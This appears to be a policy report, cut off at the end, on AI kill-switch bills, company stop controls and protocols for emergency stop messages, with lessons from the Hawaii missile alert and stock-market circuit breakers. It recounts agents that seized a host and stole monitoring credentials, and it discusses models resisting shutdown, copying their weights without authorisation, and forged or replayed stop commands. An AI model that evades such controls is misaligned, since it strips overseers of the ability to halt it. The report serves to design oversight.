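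A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, has attracted less attention but comes closer to a shared interface. The bill, by Republican Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, would direct the US standards institute NIST to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and granting or revoking their access. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that nobody can see the agents or verify who built them. Hugging Face had that problem in July, and a power to order shutdowns would not have solved it.

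In Britain, an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running there, in an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving such an order and would have to hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming operations. The American bill has none of these provisions, and they are the parts most worth copying. An order sent by ordinary email to a company that has never practised for one may well go unread over a weekend.

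Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that the House of Commons debated the amendment in June and that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). A month later the government proposed its own clause, which Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes as a broad power to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, backed by sanctions.

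### Company controls work on different things

AI companies already have ways of stopping their systems, and the July incidents led some of them to build more. OpenAI plans controls that can halt its internal activity by workload, agent or type of evaluation. These categories suit a research laboratory, which has no customer accounts to suspend. If the controls had existed on 19 July, staff could presumably have ended every run of the hacking test with one command instead of spending several hours tracking them down.

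They might have helped less with the slower part of the response, finding the last running version of the model family, because none of the three categories is a model family. A halt by workload would catch a forgotten version only if the company records which model each workload uses.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, instead blocks the agent's credentials. The agent can still make requests, but the tools refuse them. This works whichever company's model the agent uses, and it doesn't require the provider's help. But it only works on credentials that MuleSoft's software controls, and an agent may have others, as the freight company's engineer found after blocking one key.

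Each of these controls requires different information. The American bill refers to accounts, users and patterns of use, while OpenAI refers to workloads, agents and evaluations, and MuleSoft refers to credentials. A victim may know only which key was used and when. The key is enough for whoever controls the credentials, but the AI provider may never have seen it, because the deployer's program sends it directly to the tool. For these controls to work together, companies would need an identifier that follows an agent from the model to the tool, or at least an agreed way to look one up.

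### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already caused one large shutdown without a kill switch law. In June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for everyone.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A payment card or an internet address suggests where a customer is, but not which passport they hold. Many customers are also companies, whose staff come from many countries and whose own customers Anthropic never sees. As a result, a restriction on certain users, one of the milder steps in the graduated framework, became a complete withdrawal in practice.

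American customers therefore lost the models too, although the order did not concern them. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or do without. The order covered only those two models, so some customers could have moved to an older Claude, but a product built around one model often needs changes and new tests before it works properly with another. Fable 5 was back in use by mid-July, when it was among the models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs.

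The withdrawal was a fairly easy case technically. One company controlled both models, it knew exactly what the government wanted, and no agent was attacking anyone. Even so, a narrow order had very broad effects. The four abilities in the American bill would not have prevented this, because Anthropic could already suspend any account it chose but had no way to tell which ones to suspend.

### Harm to services that depend on the model

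When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. They would not have to under Lieu's bill, unless the software brought in $500 million a year. But the software might run on a model that meets the thresholds, and an order to stop that model would stop the software too. A hospital could lose a tool it relies on because of an incident at a company it has no direct dealings with.

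The bill has the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and its graduated measures include falling back to a backup or an earlier version. The fallback is a good idea, but an earlier version may share the fault that led to the order. In July, OpenAI had to stop both the main model and models derived from it. A backup from a different provider avoids this problem, but only if the hospital has set it up and tested it in advance.

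The notice to users would come after the order, and a provider can notify only its own customers. The hospital might be a customer of one of those customers, in which case the provider could not notify it directly. Suspending one account or one pattern of use does far less damage than stopping the model, which is a strong reason to fund the records that make narrow suspensions possible.

### Copies that nobody can recall

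The British government's main argument was that blocking a dangerous model at home achieves little if the model remains available abroad, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is hard to dispute for open-weight models. An order to the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, for example, could not have stopped the copy that Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July. O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded open-weight models from their 2023 framework for this reason.

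Lieu's bill does not solve the problem either. A developer that gives its weights away may earn too little from the model for the bill to cover it. The Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but a wider definition cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) in August, Lieu argued for urgency by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers do not release the weights.

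Still, every copy runs on somebody's computers, and a large model needs expensive ones. A cloud host can stop a copy on its machines without the developer's help. Sobel's amendment follows this logic, but it defines an AI system in use as one available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. That definition would not seem to cover a criminal's private copy running on a few rented servers.

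The British argument also proves less than the government suggested. It shows that Britain cannot remove a model from the world, but an emergency order is only meant to stop a particular agent that is doing damage now. If that agent runs in a British data centre, switching it off there ends the attack, at least until someone starts another copy. Such a power may still be worth having, provided nobody expects it to work in every emergency.

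### Misuse of the power to stop

A government that can switch off a widely used AI model might do so for political reasons. Lieu's bill includes some protection: a shutdown order must be proportionate, the Secretary has to report it to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the first appeal is to the official who issued the order. The company has to obey while it waits for a decision, and the bill does not provide compensation if the order turns out to be wrong. Under Sobel's amendment, the High Court could award compensation when officials step in to enforce the rules.

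The broad triggers add to the danger because models fairly often do things that nobody intended, so an official looking for a covered incident could probably find one. An order may then require a company to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. Apart from the word "proportionate", nothing in the text requires that account to be connected to the incident, though Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

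Kennedy's bill avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the company, but a company has reasons to delay. It loses money while a model is off, and it may prefer to believe the trouble is minor. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the hacking test could continue. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning cannot rest on voluntary commitments alone.

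Outsiders could also misuse a stop command. Anyone who successfully impersonated the Secretary could shut down a service that millions of people use. A command sent between companies would be even more vulnerable, because many more people could send one. The American bill does not cover how a company should check that an order is genuine. The secure channels in Sobel's amendment would help companies do this, and regular exercises could help staff learn to recognise a real order.

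### A model that resists

The bill lists a model's interference with its own shutdown as a trigger. It does not require the shutdown mechanism to work without the model's cooperation, but it should. An agent may misread, ignore or work around a prompt telling it to stop, while cutting a connection or stopping a server does not depend on the agent's compliance.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the whole debate is misplaced. According to Giella, he argues that models cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The July breach only partly supports his argument. The agents did take over computers, but the model that produced their decisions ran on OpenAI's machines, so they could not keep running when OpenAI stopped it.

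Gates has a stronger case on monitoring. OpenAI had the means to stop its agents, but a kill switch was useless during the week when the company did not know that they had attacked anyone.

However, the agents also took over a host machine and stole a monitoring tool's credentials, so they might have disabled any stop controls kept in the same place. A stop mechanism therefore needs separate machines and credentials that the agents it governs cannot reach.

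DW reports concerns that models may one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. The most likely way is probably for a model to copy its own weights to servers elsewhere without authorisation. As with an open-weight model, the developer could not switch off the copy. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its weights as a covered incident, but the resulting order would go to the developer, who could stop only the original. Whoever owns the servers would have to stop the copy, and someone would first have to find those owners and persuade them to act.

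## Alert and stop messages that already pass between organisations

None of the bills in Congress defines a message that one AI company could send to another during an emergency. Other fields already have such messages. Public authorities send disaster warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). Security teams can direct firewalls and similar equipment with OpenC2, a command language. Companies that let a user sign in with the same account can warn each other through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework when that account is compromised. AI companies could borrow from all three, but Shared Signals is probably the best starting point, because it suits companies that cooperate without taking orders from each other.

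### What a CAP message contains

A town that wants to warn people about a chemical fire may need to sound sirens, interrupt broadcasts, dial phones and change road signs. With the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), it can send one message, which each system converts into its own form. The standards body OASIS adopted the first version in 2004.

OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) requires every message to have a status field, so software can distinguish a drill from an emergency without interpreting any text. The field must contain one of five values. "Actual" means that recipients should act, "Exercise" means that only participants in the drill should act, and "Test" means that everyone should ignore the message. "System" is for the alert network's internal functions, and "Draft" is for unfinished messages.

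The message type is also compulsory. An "Alert" gives the first warning, an "Update" replaces an earlier message, and a "Cancel" withdraws one. Updates and cancellations can identify the earlier message by its sender, number and time, so a recipient handling several alerts knows which one no longer applies. Recipients can reply with "Ack" to confirm that they have received and accepted a message, or with "Error" to reject it.

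CAP rates each event in three ways instead of giving it a single level of alarm.

| Field | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | How soon recipients should act | Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future, Past, Unknown |
| Severity | The threat to life or property | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Certainty | How likely the event is | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |

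Separate ratings for urgency, severity and certainty would have been useful last summer. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on 27 June while something was still happening, but nobody knew how bad it was. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the intrusion was certain and serious, but over. A single scale from low to high might have put both in the middle.

CAP fits AI less well in other respects. It describes the affected area with coordinates, whereas an AI incident affects accounts, servers and models that could be anywhere. Users can add their own parameters, but two companies would first have to agree on what to call them.

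### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, investigated the alert. The timeline below combines the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) with accounts from MPR News (2018) and ABC7.

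| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The state's emergency agency begins an unannounced missile drill |
| 8:07 | An employee sends a real alert to the public |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts it |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system |

The supervisor who ran the drill played a recording over the phone that included the words "Exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill", which departed from the agency's script. The employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out.

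A CAP status field cannot contain both "Exercise" and "Actual", so it prevents the contradiction in the Hawaii recording, but only if the drill is sent as a CAP message. An AI company that runs drills by phone and sends real alerts by software could repeat Hawaii's mistake.

Withdrawing the alert was much harder than sending it. The agency knew within two minutes that it had made a mistake. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that emergency phone lines were meanwhile so congested that many calls did not connect.

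One of CAP's design examples is a false alarm, in which officials send a cancellation that refers to the mistaken alert. Phone systems that are still dialling stop, broadcasters announce the cancellation, and road signs return to normal. But the phone system does not call back the people it has already called. A provider that paused an agent because of a mistaken alert could likewise never learn of the cancellation and keep the agent paused. A cancellation therefore needs to reach everyone who received the original alert, including those who have already acted on it.

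Authentication does not prevent an authorised sender from issuing a false alert. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) confirmed on the day of its false alert that nobody had hacked its system. An authorised employee had sent the alert, so a digital signature, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, would have been valid. Review by a second officer could have stopped the alert.

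Authentication matters more for the correction than for the alert. People who had just read an official order to take shelter had to decide whether to trust a social media post that contradicted it. But authentication can also cause delay. The governor said he was slow to repost the correction because he did not know his Twitter password. An AI company could face a similar delay if the only person able to sign a cancellation is asleep.

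The drill caused the false alert, but the agency evidently needed practice, especially in retracting an alert. Radio World reports that the supervisor deliberately held the drill at the shift change, when responding would be difficult. Training people under difficult conditions is reasonable, provided the system makes it hard to send a real alert by accident. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards and protocols would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

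### Commands in OpenC2

CAP can recommend an action, such as "Evacuate" or "Monitor", but a person usually has to carry it out. OpenC2 is for giving commands to machines. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) describes it as a concise language for controlling cyber-defence systems, whatever product or technology they use.

Every command pairs an action with a target. For example, "deny" with a network connection tells a firewall to block that connection, and "contain" with a device number quarantines a laptop. Optional arguments set when the command starts, how long it lasts and what reply the sender wants.

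The actuator is the equipment that carries out a command. In earlier versions, a command could name it in an "actuator" field. The draft of version 2.0 that OASIS published in May 2024 replaces this field with a "profile", which names the function to perform, such as packet filtering.

The recipient answers with a numbered status code, and may add text and results. Code 200 means the command has succeeded, and 102 means it is still in progress. A 403 means the recipient has understood the command but refuses it, a 404 means it cannot find the target, and a 501 means it lacks the ability to carry out the command. With these codes, the freight company's engineer from the earlier example, who wanted a provider to stop an agent that was cancelling other people's bookings, would know to check the session number after a 404 and to phone the provider after a 403.

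A sender can also query a system before an emergency to find out which commands it supports. The engineer's company could use this to check whether the provider can pause a single session.

### Pausing an agent in OpenC2

Suppose the provider accepts OpenC2 commands and the engineer has somehow learned the agent's session number. Her request for a half-hour pause might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "stop",
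  "target": {
    "x-agent": { "session": "S-4471" }
  },
  "args": {
    "duration": 1800000,
    "response_requested": "complete",
    "comment": "Cancelling other customers' bookings"
  },
  "profile": "x-agent",
  "command_id": "freight-0417"
}
```

The duration is in milliseconds, and the engineer uses "complete" to request a reply once the agent has stopped. The message containing the command can also identify the sender and recipients and include the time and a signature. To lift the pause early, the engineer would send the action "cancel" with "freight-0417" as its target.

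The profile "x-agent" is invented, because OpenC2 has no profile for AI agents. Anyone may write a profile and add new targets to it, but adding an action requires revising the language itself. None of the 20 permitted actions is "pause". The closest is "stop", which can mean either halting a system or ending an activity, so one provider might pause the session for half an hour while another ends it permanently. If the engineer leaves out the duration, the command applies indefinitely by default.

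An agent profile could settle this by defining "stop" with a duration as a pause. It would also have to fill several other gaps.

| What the sender may need to specify | What OpenC2 already offers |
|---|---|
| A model version | A file's digital fingerprint, which could identify one set of weights but which customers rarely have |
| One agent run | A process on one machine, although a run may use several |
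| Other agents that the agent has started | A link from a process to its parent, but nothing that follows agents to other companies |
| A safe stopping point | Start and stop times only |
| Records to preserve | Separate commands such as "copy" |
| A stop that only partly worked | Free text in the reply, with no code for partial success |

The safe stopping point is the hardest to define. AEGIS (2026), an independent early draft on access controls for agents, points out that an agent may be partway through a multi-step task and may have delegated work to other agents. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one, an immediate halt leaves the customer without a lorry, so it would usually be better to let the agent finish rebooking first. In the engineer's case, each further step does more damage, so she needs an immediate halt. The message should let the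 sender choose either kind of stop, and the reply should list whatever the agent left half done.

### How one company tells another that a login is unsafe

Many people log in to work software through an identity provider, a service that confirms their identity to other companies. IT Brief UK explains that such systems used to have no way of sending security updates after login. If a thief took over an account, the other services could keep the session open for days or weeks.

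*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard channel for these updates. The company that sends them is the transmitter, and the company that subscribes to them is the receiver. A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events.

Suppose the retailer's identity provider finds that someone has stolen the login its agent uses. It cancels the session on its own side and sends the freight company a "session revoked" event. The event identifies the transmitter, the receiver and the session, and can include the time of the revocation and a reason. A transmitter that doesn't know the session number can describe the user, the device and the customer instead, and the event applies to every session that matches. The transmitter sends a separate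 "credential change" event when someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a password or certificate. It can mark both events with the same transaction number to show the freight company that they have the same cause.

The receiver then decides what to do. The transmitter seldom knows enough about the receiver's work to make that choice. Each deployment sets its own rules, which can range from treating an event as information to "mandatory enforcement". According to a Google notice reproduced by Devicebase, a receiver for Google's Workspace office software automatically ends the user's session when such an event arrives. In a white paper from the identity company SGNL, each service also defines its own policies. A bank might ask the user to log in again, while a hospital might alert an administrator first if the session belongs to a surgeon who is operating.

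Any emergency channel may be silent for months, either because nothing has happened or because the channel is broken. The framework lets the receiver check whether the channel still works by requesting a test event at any time.

### Commands and requests

OpenC2 assumes that someone has already decided to act and that the sender has the authority to give the order. This is reasonable inside one company. But the freight company has no authority over the provider, so whatever its engineer sends is a request, even if the software labels it a command.

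A request to stop needs separate replies for receipt and acceptance. The OpenC2 draft uses code 102 for both, and CAP's "Ack" also combines them. This hardly matters for a command, since a machine that receives a valid order will normally carry it out. But someone may have to think about a request, and meanwhile the engineer needs to know whether anybody is looking at it. The provider should be able to reply "received" at once, then "agreed" or "refused", and "stopped" once it has done so.

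Shared Signals avoids the question of authority because a "session revoked" event only reports what the transmitter has done. But an acknowledgement confirms only delivery, so the transmitter may never receive confirmation of what the receiver did next. This is tolerable for a stolen password, which the transmitter has already blocked on its own side, but not for a runaway agent that only the receiver can stop.

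Companies could combine the two approaches by treating most messages as information and agreeing in advance on a few that the receiver's software acts on immediately. A sensible candidate would be a request to pause one session briefly, sent by a known tool owner who reports damage in progress. A mistaken pause would usually do little harm, and a person could decide during the pause whether a longer one is needed.

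### Forged and stolen stop commands

If software obeys stop messages automatically, people will try to fake them. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a poor model for preventing this because it makes signatures optional. A system that cannot verify a signature must still process the alert, though it should tell the user that verification failed. This makes sense for a tsunami warning, since ignoring a real one could kill people. A provider that cannot verify a stop message should have someone check it before shutting down a customer.

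The OpenC2 draft recommends signatures unless something else protects the message, but it does not cover how the recipient finds the sender's public key, which is needed to check the signature. One company can install the keys on its own machines, but hundreds of companies would need a directory that somebody maintains. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, requires a signature on every event and has the receiver fetch the key from an address that the transmitter publishes. The signature proves which transmitter sent the message, but not that the transmitter is telling the truth.

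Other attacks remain possible even with signatures. OASIS warned in a 2022 architecture document that attackers may replay a genuine command or take over a legitimate sender. A replayed command still has a valid signature, so the recipient must also check its number and date. Taking over a sender is worse, because the attacker can then sign any command. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents stole credentials in July. The best defence is to limit what each sender can request. The freight company should be able to request a pause only for sessions that have used its booking service. Anything larger, such as stopping a whole model, should require approval from a second officer, a safeguard that Hawaii lacked.

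An attacker may not need to forge a message. The same document notes that someone who knows how a system responds can provoke it into cutting off legitimate users. A person with the retailer's stolen key could make a few hundred absurd bookings and wait for the freight company to have the retailer's agent stopped. The engineer's message would be genuine and sent in good faith, but the retailer would still lose its agent for the night. Only a quick way to appeal the stop and restart the agent would help.

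### Use in 2025 and 2026

CAP is well established. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2* (2010) records that the UN's telecommunications agency has approved CAP as one of its own standards. The US public alert system has a dedicated version, and the World Meteorological Organization teaches CAP to forecasters. None of CAP's standard fields refers to AI agents, and its users have had little reason to add one that does.

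OpenC2 is in much worse shape. In *A Farewell as I Retire*, the committee's secretary admitted in April 2025 that OpenC2 "hasn't (yet) achieved what we've hoped for" (Lemire, 2025). That August, Maroney (2025) reported in *Meeting Cadence* being alone on a working call. An organiser from the US National Security Agency apologised for failing to cancel the call and planned to cancel that month's committee meeting too. AI companies can still copy OpenC2's structure, which is clear and free to use, but they should not count on an active community to maintain it.

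Shared Signals is newer and growing. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework and two sets of events as final standards in September 2025. Its working group reports that some of the largest cloud services use the framework. Google was still running its receiver in a closed trial when it published its notice.

The framework covers "human or robotic" users, so a company can already send a "session revoked" event about an agent that has its own login. It has no event for an agent that misbehaves while using a valid login, as the retailer's agent did. An article on DZone adds custom events for anomalous behaviour and for attempts to gain extra privileges. Custom events work only between companies that have agreed on them, and the July 2026 interoperability draft includes none for agents. The draft requires companies to support two ways of naming a user, an email address or an account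 number with its issuer, and neither identifies a particular agent run. Many agents borrow an employee's login, and revoking that login also locks out the employee.

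## Trading halts and the common audit trail in US stock markets

Whoever receives a stop request may have to decide at night, with little information, whether to agree to it. US stock exchanges compete for business, but they have largely removed that decision with a rule, fixed in advance, that halts trading on all of them if share prices fall far enough in a day. The industry adopted the first version of this rule the year after a crash. A shared record of every order took much longer, with regulators proposing it in 2010 and the exchanges finishing it in 2024. The industry is still arguing about who should run it and who should pay.

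### The rule for market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. The industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers the next year, according to Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, which gives investors time to find out what has happened and decide whether to buy. A Federal Register notice (2011) compares the halts to a "speed bump" for very rapid falls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, did not intend the halts to keep prices from settling at a new level.

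Trading halted under this rule only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. At the time, the thresholds were fixed numbers of points, and the Dow had risen so much that a 350-point fall, enough to trigger a first halt, was less than 5% of its value. The exchanges soon switched to percentages. Any threshold in an emergency rule can become outdated in this way, which is a good reason for the AI Kill Switch Act to have its definitions updated every year.

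In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. The lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was then a 10% fall, and no halt took place. In 2012, all the stock exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, adopted uniform rules with lower thresholds (Federal Register, 2020). These rules compare the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. A 7% fall halts trading, so if the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, trading halts today at 6,510.

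| Level | Fall from the previous close | Trigger after a close of 7,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | Trading halts for 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | Trading halts for another 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), because a pause just before the 4 p.m. close would leave little time to trade again. Level 3 can end trading at any time in the session.

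Nobody has to order a halt or persuade others to join it. The markets calculate the three trigger values each day, according to CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*, and futures exchanges take part as well as stock exchanges. Trading venues receive halt notices through shared data feeds that also combine prices from all the exchanges. Because traders use these feeds all day, somebody would notice a fault within seconds, even without test messages.

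The rule applies only when the index falls steeply within a day. An index that lost 6% a day for five days would fall by 27% without a halt. The rule can also fail to trigger when the fault is at one firm. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, while the index hardly moved. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) lists Knight's out-of-control algorithms among the events that made orderly trading a concern for regulators. US markets also have pauses for individual stocks, which are a closer model for stopping a single runaway agent.

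### The four halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 reached Level 1 on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On the first three of those days, it did so within six minutes of the opening and closed below the level at which trading had halted. On 16 March it finished about 12% down. The halts on those three days clearly failed to stop prices falling, but it is harder to judge whether they worked as a way to slow trading, which depends on whether trading was more orderly after the pause.

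The exchanges and FINRA examined the halts at the SEC's request, with advisers from firms such as the fund manager BlackRock. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges were judging their own rule. The 2012 rules were still a pilot, and that summer the New York Stock Exchange applied to make them permanent.

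Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges used detailed trading data to study the same four halts. They found that, on average, selling pressure eased and share prices stabilised once trading resumed. They also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt. This is the opposite of a "magnet effect", in which investors who know that trading will stop at a 7% fall may rush to sell at 6%, and the rush could cause the halt.

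This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. WFE represents exchanges, and the study covers only four halts in ten days. Three of them came so soon after the opening that a rush had only minutes to develop. Nobody can observe how trading on those days would have gone without circuit breakers.

Economists can make that comparison in a model, and the results are less favourable to circuit breakers. MIT Sloan describes work by its finance professor Hui Chen and co-authors, who simulated the same market with and without a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker generally lowered prices, because investors who might be unable to sell during a panic will pay less for a share today. It also made prices more volatile and a halt more likely, so the model did produce a magnet effect.

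The two findings could both be true, because WFE measured behaviour in the minutes around actual halts, while the model also includes the effect on ordinary days, when investors know that a halt is possible. The model's results depend on its assumptions about investors, though, whereas the WFE study used real trades. March 2020 offers little support for the fear that an announced threshold will make investors rush to sell, but four halts are too few to dismiss it.

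### Five months to explain a few minutes

The flash crash took place on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. A trader who wanted to protect a shareholding used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster as trading volume rose. For example, it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which the market traded 40,000.

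A five-second halt in trading of these futures helped to end the fall. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts traded, triggered the halt automatically when it detected a risk of cascading price falls. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover.

Explaining the crash took much longer. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published preliminary findings after twelve days. Their final report came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

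The investigators had plenty of records, but the records were hard to combine. Gensler (2023), a later SEC chair, recalled that the exchanges' audit trails differed in scope, format, completeness and accuracy, and that regulators had no consolidated order data ready to use. One audit trail had covered Nasdaq-listed shares since the late 1990s, and another covered options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a set price. A third system, which began as questionnaires on blue paper, covered only completed trades, although crash investigators also need to see the orders that traders changed or cancelled.

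The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that two sets of records need a field in common before anyone can link them. The freight company and the AI provider in the earlier example had no such field, so converting their files to one format would not have been enough.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links orders

Three weeks after the flash crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of all orders in US stocks and options.

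Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker numbers the order A-17 and passes it to a second broker, who numbers it B-902 and sends it to an exchange. The exchange assigns its own number and makes the sale. Each firm reports what it did under its own number, along with details that identify the order as it passed from one firm to the next. The CAT's central database uses these details to link A-17 to B-902 and then to the exchange's number, a method the plan calls a "daisy chain". It then gives the whole sequence one CAT-Order-ID.

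This design is worth copying for traces of AI agents. The firms can keep their existing systems and don't have to agree on an order number before an order starts. They only have to report each handover accurately. If one firm fails to do so, the chain breaks at that point, but the records on either side are still usable.

The CAT also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers, so an investigator can trace one customer's sales through five firms without learning the customer's name.

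Accurate clocks help investigators put events in order. Under the SEC's latest proposal, described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders within one second. Firms would check them before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond standard can still differ by a tenth of a second. A trading program can send many orders in that time, so investigators also need the links between order numbers. AI agents usually take seconds over each step, so a 50-millisecond standard would probably be more than adequate for them.

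The CAT is far too slow to help stop anything in an emergency. Firms report by the next morning, and under the original plan regulators had to wait five trading days for fully corrected and linked records, though that is a great improvement on five months.

The CAT covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not contain the order for 75,000 futures contracts that set off the flash crash. Regulators would still have to get the record of that order separately and match it to the CAT data.

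### Costs, privacy and lawsuits

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in 2016 and expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. After cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still nearly three times the SEC's estimate.

Much of the increase comes from volume. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. Options account for much of the growth, because trading programs constantly revise the prices they offer. The options markets produced 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on a typical day in March 2025. Even at the 2025 budget, a million records cost less than two dollars. The SEC wrongly assumed that the number of records would stay manageable, and anyone who plans to log every action of every AI agent could easily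 make the same mistake.

The parties also disagreed about who should decide what to spend. The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT jointly, with one vote each, but many exchanges belong to the same few companies. FINRA complained that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Brokers have only a committee whose advice the owners may ignore. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on plans of this kind. The SEC has no vote either, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) points out, although it ordered the system and uses the data.

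Under the current funding model, exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the CAT's cost, buyers' brokers pay another third and sellers' brokers pay the rest. Brokers pay two thirds in total but have no vote. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier model in 2025. The SEC approved a revised one on 16 March 2026, and opponents returned to court eight days later. Another lawsuit, in Texas, challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

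A separate dispute concerned privacy, because the original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the system. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and most names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the data they had already collected. Regulators who need a name must now ask the broker. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that opposed the data collection, who called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

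The CAT can still follow a customer from broker to broker without the names. If the designers had used only codes from the start, they could have avoided much of this fight. Designers of a log for AI agents will face a harder version of the problem, because prompts can contain personal details that are difficult to separate from the evidence.

Brokers have also objected to how the SEC uses the data. *Government in the Dark*, from SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, criticises the agency for relying on CAT records when it writes major new rules. AI companies would have a similar worry, and may be willing to hand over records for investigating an emergency but not for drafting regulations.

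On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. The proposal would repeal the 2012 rule that made the exchanges build the system. Exchanges and brokers would send much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would pay. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Large exchange companies, including Nasdaq and Cboe, had already supported public funding, as had FINRA and SIFMA. Public funding would relieve the companies that now pay for the CAT, but the SEC would depend on Congress to provide the money every year.

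### Why the pause came before the log

| Year | Trading halts | Common log |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | The industry adopts market-wide halts | |
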